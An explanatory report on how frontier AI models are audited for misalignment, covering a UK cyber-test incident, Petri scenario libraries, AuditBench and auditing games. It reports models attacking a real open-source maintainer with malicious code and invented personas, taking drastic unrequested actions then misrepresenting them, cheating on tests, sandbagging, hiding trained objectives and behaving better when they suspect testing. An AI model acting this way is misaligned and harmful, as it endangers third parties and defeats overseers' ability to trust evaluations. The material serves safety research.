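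The frameworks contain almost no commitment to look for dangers they don't already list. No company scored above 10% for identifying unknown risks, which means that each framework barely covers the subject. Amazon and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, suggest that red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA may test for "emerging risks", but none of the twelve describes a deliberate search for new kinds of danger. They scored just as badly for using red-teaming results to update their threat models, so a red teamer who discovered a new danger would have no guaranteed way of getting it added to the list.

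Few companies explain why they leave some risks out. Cohere, which does, excludes radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because studies of their likelihood use immature methods. That may justify not setting a precise threshold yet, but companies still have good reason to investigate these risks, because the methods will probably stay immature if nobody does.

The scores measure written promises, and a company may look for unknown dangers without having promised to. For example, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for its Mythos Preview model covers the tests its policies require and also a wide-ranging alignment assessment. Anthropic's score also describes an earlier policy, because the researchers graded the May 2025 version, which the company replaced in February 2026.

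The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, requires more of its signatories. They must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also identify other large-scale risks that their model might pose, taking into account past incidents and near misses, and their evaluations must include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories must submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

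The Code therefore combines a short checklist with a duty to look beyond it. That duty is much harder to enforce than the checklist. A regulator can easily see whether a company tested for cyber risk, but a company that reports no new risks may have searched well and found none, or hardly searched.

### A cyber test that uncovered dishonesty

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran what it considered a routine evaluation to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It tested seven models on the two ranges, with 122 runs in total. To find out the most the models could do, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

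According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

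Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. It was trying to solve the challenge, and the instructions didn't rule out using the internet this way. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it had to exceed the intended limits to succeed. But agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

UK AISI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability, and a score for progress through the range would not have recorded the fake identities. It found them after a general security alarm flagged unusual data leaving the system on 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began. UK AISI acknowledged that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

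The capability test was still useful for finding misalignment, because it gave the models a very hard task, many hours to work on it and real people within reach, a combination few honesty tests would have recreated. The weakness was in what the evaluators planned to record. A team could keep the same cyber test and also have someone read the transcripts for dishonesty.

### Turning the surprise into a test

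Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed up the incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They resumed Mythos 5's work in a simulation from the point just before it submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full record with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the situation.

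After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 edits. Adding a section with instructions not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. If evaluators had used a checklist item to ask the model whether such an attack was acceptable, they would often have received a reassuring answer and learned little about what the model would do.

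The researchers also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios to see how widespread the behaviour was. In each, they gave a model a hacking challenge with a clear target and measured whether it tried to deliver malicious code to anyone else. The table shows how often eight models did so, and the main explanation in their reasoning when they did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
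|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 would get the same mark on a checklist, but their results probably mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might carry out the attack. This is a reason to look at capability and misalignment results together.

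The results also depended on where the test started. GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 rarely or never delivered malicious code in the new scenarios, but all three frequently continued the attack when the researchers placed them in the middle of the original incident. Models may be much more likely to finish an attack already under way than to begin one. Two evaluators who each ran a different one of these tests could reach very different views of the same model.

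Even the low scores of the newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret, because those models suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's results may instead overstate its misbehaviour, since it usually stated that its tool results were fabricated and might have been more careful with real ones. The researchers recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model mentions that it may be in a simulation, partly because Mythos 5 had described its real target as simulated.

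Within three months, AISI had built a repeatable test for a failure it hadn't expected. None of the twelve frameworks contains a clear commitment to do this. But the new test covers only one kind of attack during hacking challenges. Evaluators would need something broader, such as an open-ended misalignment audit, to find a failure unlike this one.

### When a result falls close to the line

Evaluators can also disagree about a danger that is already on the list. Anthropic watches for the point at which AI greatly speeds up AI research, because capabilities might then improve faster than people can make them safe. In an August 2026 risk report, the company described a large speed-up but estimated it at less than double.

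METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read a private version of the report and found it less certain than the public one. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from one of the main indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

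In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two organisations therefore disagreed much more about whether the models had reached the threshold than about how dangerous they were.

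METR also made its own estimate, for which its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but was very unsure of this.

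That range is too wide to show whether progress has doubled. A yes-or-no threshold hides this uncertainty, because 1.97 and 1.1 both count as "less than two". It would help to report the estimate and its range alongside the verdict, and to add a safety margin, which SaferAI's researchers recommend because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. If the company had to act at 1.5, for example, it would matter much less whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2.03.

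METR had also found problems with an earlier report, Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the same risk, which relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. An evaluation can therefore miss a danger it tests for because its measurement is too weak.

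In November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Changing what counts as evidence can move a model across a threshold without any new test result.

### What embedded assessors agree to look for

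METR could challenge Anthropic's conclusion because it had access to private data. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

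Each of OpenAI's assessors works within an agreed scope, which influences their findings much as written instructions influence a red teamer's. METR similarly spent its eleven weeks at Anthropic on one question, whether AI was speeding up research. Its staff could have noticed an unrelated problem in the data, but they had no reason to search for one. More assessors will widen coverage only if they examine different things or have time to follow up whatever seems odd.

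The terms of an investigation can allow it to find problems nobody expected. After some of Anthropic's own cyber tests accidentally gave models access to the open internet, METR agreed to investigate. Anthropic gave METR transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents and allowed staff to share confidential information, so METR could look for incidents that nobody had reported. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed.

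Assessors also can't test a model if the developer doesn't give them access to it. Anthropic kept a later Claude model out of AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, and had paused some outside cyber evaluations after the July incident. A pause may be sensible while everyone improves their security, but it stops the kind of test that uncovered the problem.

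Limited time can restrict what evaluators find as much as limited access does. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before letting it work as an agent across the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic had been concerned about long tasks on connected systems, and evaluators can't reproduce many of those in a day.

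Even when assessors have enough access and time, the public may see only part of the result. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning as thoroughly as METR checked Anthropic's. Publishing the scope of each assessment agreement would let outsiders see which questions nobody has asked, without revealing technical secrets.

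## What do misalignment audits find when they start from a library of scenarios?

Misalignment auditors usually have no threshold to test against, so many start from imagined situations in which a model might misbehave. One widely used tool is Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025. Anthropic has used it in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and says the UK AI Security Institute also relies on it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

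### How a Petri audit works

An audit involves three AI models: an auditor that runs the test, a target that undergoes it and a judge that scores the record. It has five steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario. One built-in seed, for example, concerns flattery of a user in a manic episode.
2. The auditor makes a plan. It invents the user and drafts a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer would give the target.
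3. The auditor talks to the target, playing the user and also making up the results of any tools. If the target searches an inbox, the auditor writes the emails it finds. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try a different approach.
4. The judge reads the transcript and scores it on a list of dimensions, such as deception, sycophancy and awareness of being tested.
5. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

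Without a tool like *Inspect Petri*, researchers have to build each simulated office or software project by hand. According to Meridian Labs' current documentation, a full run of the tool's more than 170 built-in seeds typically takes a few hours. The judge gives each transcript a score from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions and cites the messages that justify each score.

Petri's seeds are a case library, and its scoring dimensions are a taxonomy. A failure appears in the results only if some seed elicits it and some dimension covers it. The taxonomy is less restrictive because it includes broad dimensions such as "concerning", which can catch odd behaviour that no specific dimension describes. The seeds have no equivalent, so if no scenario gives the target a reason to misbehave in a certain way, the judge will have no such behaviour to score.

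As in Anthropic's larger audits, the mix of seeds also affects the scores. In Petri's first results, average scores for overall misaligned behaviour ran from about 0.15 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, while average sycophancy scores were all below about 0.04. These low scores don't show that sycophancy was rare in ordinary use. Suppose 5 of 181 seeds invite flattery, and a model scores 1 for sycophancy on those and 0 on the rest. Its average would be about 0.03. Adding 20 more such seeds would raise the same model's average to about 0.12.

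### What the first library turned up

For the first release, Anthropic ran 111 seed scenarios on 14 models. The company called the results very provisional, partly because that is too few scenarios to explore many unusual behaviours.

One recurring behaviour was whistleblowing, in which a model decides on its own to report wrongdoing by the organisation it works for. It happened when the simulated developers gave the model powerful tools, wide access to information and explicit permission to act independently. Anthropic had described a similar scenario in an earlier system card, so the behaviour was not entirely unexpected.

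The researchers then wrote scenarios to find out what caused the whistleblowing. They gave models a routine task at an invented company, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and buried evidence of wrongdoing in the files. They removed one feature at a time. Taking away the model's freedom to act generally reduced whistleblowing the most. Whistleblowing also fell when the company's leaders were not involved, or when there was no wrongdoing. But some models tried to report companies for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water in the sea. Anthropic suggests that these models were partly following familiar story patterns rather than trying to prevent harm.

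Case libraries do this well. The researchers needed a particular scenario they could change to learn why the behaviour occurred, whereas a score for "whistleblowing" could only have shown that it did.

### How the library grew

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181. Some of the new scenarios involve collusion between AI agents, professional duties that conflict with ethics, or private information that could clear someone of blame. In others, the target can call on a second model that has no safety training.

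Anthropic's seed writers first list as many behaviours and situations as they can, drawing on real incidents, published research and conversations with colleagues. They then draft seeds, drop those that seem redundant or uninformative, and try the rest on a few models. They sometimes include older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet because these misbehave more readily, which helps the writers see whether a seed works.

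That last step is practical, but it probably biases the library towards failures that existing models already show. A scenario that elicits failures only from a more capable model may look uninformative when the writers test it on an older one. Anthropic's advice to consider behaviours that might matter only for future models should help, if the filtering doesn't remove the seeds for those behaviours.

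Reading the transcripts, the researchers also found that Grok 4, which had a high score for deceiving users, often took drastic steps nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned. A developer trying to fix the deception would need to know that it usually followed another failure, which separate scores could have hidden.

Petri 3.0 made the auditor and target easier to modify separately. It also connected Petri to Bloom, an Anthropic tool that writes many tests for one chosen behaviour. Researchers can search widely with Petri, then use Bloom to measure what they find. Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that outsiders can see Petri's results as neutral.

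### What happened when an investigator received Petri's results

None of this shows how much a scenario library misses. AuditBench measures this more directly because its faults are planted. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of the 14 behaviours into four versions of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model. They trained each version on either documents or demonstrations, and used one of two methods to stop it revealing the behaviour. People did the searching in earlier auditing games, but AuditBench uses an AI investigator, so researchers can repeat the search hundreds of times.

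For each of the 56 models, the researchers ran 106 of Petri's original seeds three times, which produced about 318 transcripts. They kept the 50 that the judge rated most concerning and bizarre. The investigator could read summaries of these 50, open any full transcript, and chat with the model itself. In a separate set of runs, it could only chat with the model.

The investigator named the planted behaviour in 30.9% of runs with Petri's results and in 35.5% without them. The overall difference is small, but the investigator did better with the results on some behaviours and worse on others. One planted behaviour was excessive deference, in which a model agrees with users even when they are wrong. The investigator identified it in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's results and in 17 of 64 without them. Another was strong concern for animal welfare, which led a model to withhold information from users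 who might harm animals. The investigator identified this behaviour in 37 runs with Petri's results and in 60 without them.

These two differences almost cancel out, so the overall deficit of roughly 40 runs out of 896 came from the other twelve behaviours. The library more than doubled detection of one fault and cut detection of another by over a third, but a team that looked only at the totals would conclude that it made little difference.

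Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that Petri helps with behaviours that emerge over several turns, which single messages only sometimes elicit. They attribute its weakness to the default seeds, which cover a fairly narrow range of scenarios, mostly high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. A model that cares too much about animals has little chance to show it when the scenario is about preventing its own shutdown. Selecting the 50 most concerning and bizarre transcripts may have made this worse, since mild or reasonable-sounding behaviour is unlikely to put a transcript among them.

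### Why the library hid a fault that was easy to find

The seeds' narrow range can explain why Petri's transcripts contained little about animals, but not why the investigator did worse with them than with no transcripts at all, since the investigator could still ask the model anything.

When the investigator read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did without them. In half of these runs, it used its questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. It almost never raised that idea in runs without Petri. Reading the summaries did not directly use up the investigator's budget, because they did not count towards its 25,000-token limit, but they seem to have replaced its own exploration.

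In AuditBench, adding the library to an ordinary search led the investigator to miss a fault that it would otherwise have found more than nine times out of ten. This is more serious than a gap in coverage, because a library that only left things out could not have made the ordinary search worse. The result resembles the experience of the student red teamers who said that an AI model's examples had limited their ideas.

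One possible remedy is to have the investigator explore and write down its guesses before it sees any library results, much as auditors can rate a risk before they see last year's rating. Another is to run the two searches separately and combine their guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues tested neither, and running separate searches would take about twice as much work and produce more wrong guesses to check.

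The investigator also misread some evidence that Petri did provide. One audited model had a habit of becoming much more cheerful as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this rising enthusiasm directly, but the investigator took it for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour. Unlike growing cheerfulness, sycophancy is a familiar category of misalignment, so the investigator model may have assigned the problem to the closest familiar category, as people have in other cases.

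### Which tools did better

The best tools in AuditBench generated many varied prompts. Each used a second model to write up to 100 prompts at a time, ran them all on the target and gave the investigator the results. The investigator could add a hint about what to look for. The researchers combined this with three techniques:

- **Text completion:** the target continues a piece of plain text, with none of the formatting that marks a chat.
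- **User sampling:** the target writes what the user might say next, instead of answering as an assistant.
- **Prefilling:** the investigator writes the first words of the target's answer, and the target has to continue from there.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it named the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
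| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of these three techniques without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri's results | 30.9% |
| "Honesty steering", which alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The techniques made no difference by themselves, so the gain came from the generated prompts. Part of the gain came from variety, but the tools also did work that the investigator tended to skip. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it.

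User sampling, in which the target model writes the user's side of a conversation, can produce fresh prompts that reveal behaviour a fixed library would probably miss. One target model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everybody else. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. But under user sampling, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. To include this test in a scenario library, someone would have had to guess in advance that the user's employer mattered.

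These gains depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. The technique elicits the same kind of text those models were trained on, so it may have succeeded partly by getting them to repeat their training material. Models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing were much harder to audit. No tool raised the success rate on them by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools lowered it. If a real model's faults come from rewards for bad behaviour rather than from documents describing it, the results on these harder models are probably the better guide.

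### Why good evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what an investigator achieves with it the "tool-to-agent gap". They say it can arise because investigators don't use the tool enough, get distracted by noise, or see the right evidence but don't think of the right explanation.

Honesty steering often made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

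The third problem arose with tools for examining a model's internal activity. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known tests. A tool that labels patterns in the model's activity flagged one related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code but didn't check for this trick.

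The same tool worked well in another case. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. When the tool flagged patterns related to AI governance and criticism of government, the investigator asked about AI policy and identified the hostility in 8 of 16. Clues seem to help most when they suggest an obvious next question, so a case library's transcript summaries may be more useful if they list what was strange and also propose how to follow it up.

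### How far the AuditBench result applies

The comparison used an early version of Petri that lacked the 70 scenarios and the realism measures added in January 2026. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that also served as Petri's auditor. A stronger investigator might be better at using Petri's results without abandoning its own search.

The choice of planted faults matters at least as much. They include flattery, self-promotion, invented citations and defending the dignity of objects. Few resemble the sabotage that many of Petri's seeds were written to provoke. If the researchers had planted a tendency to disable monitoring, the same library might have done very well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a library's subject matter determines which faults it helps to find, and weaker evidence that scenario libraries generally do worse than free exploration.

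Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, since this kind of narrow training leaves clear traces inside a model. However, the scoring could understate what investigators found, because Llama had some quirks of its own, and an investigator who reported one of those instead of the planted behaviour got no credit.

The researchers found an unplanned fault when they had a model scan 11,060 transcripts for anything odd apart from the planted behaviours. In about a fifth of the transcripts, the target added invented user messages to the end of its answers. A mistake in the training data caused this, so the researchers corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Their main measure would not have revealed the problem, because it counted only whether the investigator named the planted behaviour.

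### How a reused library becomes recognisable

Evaluators need to reuse scenarios to compare one model with the next, but each reuse makes it more likely that future models will learn to recognize the test.

The answers to a published test can leak to the models taking it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this happening with BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure information online. Its answers had spread across the web in papers, blog posts and software discussions, where a model could find them during the test. In some cases, Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Test material can also end up in a model's training data, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for building Bloom to generate new tests.

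Petri is less vulnerable to this kind of leak, even though its seeds are public, because the auditor writes a new conversation each time and there is no answer to look up. But *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that two runs of the same seed may therefore differ in their data, user and software, so researchers can't easily compare them or tell which detail changed the target's behaviour.

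A model can also recognise that a scenario is a test even if it has never seen that scenario before. *Petri 2.0* distinguishes clues in the simulated environment, such as a user who behaves implausibly, tools that contradict each other or an obviously planted temptation, from clues in the task itself. A scenario that gives a model unusual authority and access to secret documents looks like a test however well the auditor writes it, and removing those features would remove what the seed is meant to test.

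### What makes an audit more realistic

Anthropic tried two remedies for clues in the environment. One was a classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back for rewriting any that seem unrealistic. The other was to rewrite the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places, removing hints that nobody was watching, and placing temptations later in the conversation, where they were less obvious.

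They tested the classifier and the new seeds on ten models and measured how often a model said it was being tested. On Claude models, the median reduction was 37.2% with the classifier, 21.7% with the new seeds and 47.3% with both. These are relative reductions, so a 47.3% reduction would take a model from voicing suspicion in 40% of transcripts to about 21%. The measure leaves out suspicions that a model doesn't voice, and Anthropic had no firm evidence about how much those fell.

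Making the scenarios more realistic led several models to take fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the temptation because it was now hidden among ordinary material. A more realistic scenario can therefore lower a model's misbehaviour score without the model being any safer, so evaluators should check that the model noticed the opportunity to misbehave before counting its inaction as restraint.

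*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures how realistic audits are without relying on what the target says. The researchers showed a judge model one audit transcript and one transcript of real use, and asked which was the test. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which the judge picked wrongly, so 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. On five scenarios about cheating on coding tasks, the ordinary Petri auditor scored 4.6%. When the researchers gave it real system prompts, tool descriptions and software projects to work from, the rate rose to 32.8%. The target, Sonnet 4.5, cheated about as often as before, so signs that it was being tested had apparently made little difference to that model's behaviour.

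The same materials barely helped in a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown. The win rate stayed near zero with the materials alone, rose to 15.0% after the researchers rewrote the seed, and reached 19.3% when they combined the two. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests. High-stakes sabotage, the focus of Petri's original seeds, is thus also the hardest kind of scenario to disguise.

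More natural wording is not enough to make an audit realistic either. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a tool that wrote user messages that were hard to distinguish from real ones. Giving the tool to a Petri auditor did not make the full audits more realistic.

An add-on called Dish goes further by running the target inside the software that its customers use. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the target then sees its real instructions and tools, and the auditor interacts with it as a user would. This leaves fewer invented details for the target to notice. However, evaluators have to opt in to these protections, because Dish is installed separately and Petri's realism filter is off by default.

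### How much newer models recognise and react

Models' awareness of being evaluated kept rising during 2026. In its June system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model said significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. In the Mythos 5 card from the same month, Anthropic warned that the model's evaluation awareness was significant and not always voiced, so it introduced more detailed measurements of that awareness.

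By November, the company was looking for test awareness in the model's internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes these figures from the system card and complains that the card gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

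How evaluators should read the results depends on whether a model behaves better or worse when it suspects a test. A model that behaves better will look safer than it is. But a model may also become more reckless if it believes nothing is real. Mythos 5 may have done so during the UK institute's cyber tests, when it described its real target as simulated.

A small experiment suggests that Fable 5.2 behaves better when told it is being tested. For the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, then repeated it with one added sentence telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

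Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts across a larger set of tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, roughly a third of the rate for Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark task whose scoring happened to have flaws, and peralice judged that it lied and exploited weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 overall. The work took only a couple of days and used a single ordinary task as a control, and its author calls it tentative. If the pattern holds, a library of planted opportunities would make Fable 5.2 appear to cheat about a third as often as Opus 5.5 when the two behave much alike. Evaluators could check for this by also using tasks whose flaws nobody planted, or by continuing transcripts of real use.

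## What do open-ended audits find that targeted tests do not?

A targeted test checks whether a model does one particular thing. In an open-ended audit, investigators have to work out for themselves what might be wrong. Researchers can measure how well investigators do this with an auditing game. One team deliberately trains a fault into a model, other teams investigate the model without knowing what the fault is, and the first team grades their answers.

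### A fault behind 52 odd habits

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a game in which a single hidden objective explained dozens of a model's seemingly unrelated habits. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI model meant to score answers as people would. The red team invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even an omelette. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-written documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

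The resulting model also exploited the other five errors and new ones that it learned of only during testing. Because these habits had nothing in common except that the model had learned they would score well, the researchers concluded that its general objective was to do whatever reward models rate highly. The model readily admitted this at first, so they also trained it never to give the reason for its behavior.

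Targeted tests would probably have missed this model's objective, which was to get high scores from the system that rated it. Few evaluators would think to test for chocolate in omelettes, and correcting that habit would leave 51 others. An ordinary sycophancy test checks only whether a model flatters its users.

### How three teams found the cause

Four teams of researchers investigated the model. Three could search a sample of its training data, and the fourth could not. After the teams had explored freely for a while, the organisers told them all about one of the 52 habits and asked for its cause and for any other habits with the same cause. This hint made the game easier than an audit of a new model, where nobody gives the auditors a habit to start from.

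The teams chatted with the model and listed its quirks. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the opening of a private note about what the model should not mention, and the model sometimes continued the note by writing that it was avoiding the subject of reward models.

All three teams with training data found the documents about reward models and used them to identify the 52 errors. The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes and relied on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which features became active, and found training documents that activated the same features.

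The researchers later found that an ordinary search of the training data, using the same sentence, turned up the documents just as well, although this had at first looked like a way to extract secrets from a model. The autoencoder did have an advantage when the search started from a symptom. A search based on the chocolate omelette recipe returned only more recipes, whereas the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward model errors. The researchers switched those features on and off and confirmed that the features caused the model to add chocolate.

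The team without training data failed to find the objective. With only one such team, we can't separate the effect of access from the effect of skill, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared. Real faults may also leave no set of documents that explains them. The documents also made this model unusually likely to reveal information about the reward model errors. When the researchers let it write from an empty prompt, 2.4% of its outputs did so. One researcher expected almost none to do so if the documents had been part of the model's original training data.

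### Three agents with different tasks

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start fresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic introduced three auditing agents that search in different ways.

| Agent | What it starts with | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | The model from the auditing game, with tools for chatting, searching training data and examining internal features | Finding the hidden objective | 13% of runs, or 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many runs |
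| Evaluation agent | A description of one behaviour | Building a test that tells models with the behaviour from models without it | 88% of runs |
| Breadth-first agent | Many seed instructions, with no planted behaviour named | Bringing out the planted behaviour in conversation | 7 of 10 behaviours |

These percentages can't be ranked, because the tasks differ so much. The investigator had to explain a fault that the model had been trained to conceal, while the evaluation agent already knew which behaviour to test. The other two agents also faced easier targets, ordinary models whose quirks came from written instructions instead of training.

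The investigator often settled on an early hypothesis and kept pursuing it, as AuditBench's investigator did after reading Petri's summaries. Pooling separate runs helped because they could start in different directions. The pooling agent started with ten reports, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Boyer, 2025), a set of reading-group notes on Anthropic's full report. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, about 75% of ten-report batches would contain at least one correct answer. The pooled success rate was only 42%, so the agent may often have failed to recognise a correct report among the wrong ones.

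Ten reports also take a lot of running time, since each run took three to eight hours. Anthropic had used this game while developing the investigator, so the agent may do worse on other models. When Anthropic tried it on production models, the agent found that they would generate harmful content, but it missed subtler behaviours such as blackmail and taking too much initiative.

The evaluation agent's tests tended to have too many measures, too few samples and unrealistic prompts. Boyer reports that giving the agent an example of the behaviour made its tests worse. The notes don't explain why, but the agent may have written tests too similar to the example.

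The breadth-first agent left people with the most reading. It ran each of 255 seed instructions twice, and software narrowed the 510 conversations to the 60 most concerning. Its score may also be somewhat too high, because the planted behaviour was written in the target's instructions and the agent sometimes used those instructions to elicit it.

### Behaviours that several agents missed

The evaluation agent had trouble with three of the ten planted behaviours:

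- **Self-promotion:** the model talks up its own abilities.
- **Hard-coding test cases:** the model writes code that passes the known tests without solving the problem.
- **Research sandbagging:** the model quietly does worse work on AI safety research.

The breadth-first agent struggled with the same behaviours, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*. Boyer also describes a version of the investigator that searched for the ten behaviours without being given descriptions of them. It too failed to identify hard-coding and research sandbagging after 50 runs on each behaviour.

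Agents with very different schemes missed some of the same faults, so reorganising the search will not always be enough to find them. The breadth-first agent's coding problems were not very hard, so a model had little need to hard-code the answers. Research sandbagging can look like an honest mistake in any one transcript. To detect it, an auditor would probably need to compare the model's work on safety research with its work on similar tasks in other fields.

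### A pattern nobody had planted

The breadth-first agent, which Anthropic developed to assess Claude Opus 4, helped to reveal a behaviour that no one had planned. In long conversations, the model tended to drift into gratitude, mysticism and talk of cosmic unity. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning that conversations moved towards it from many different starting points.

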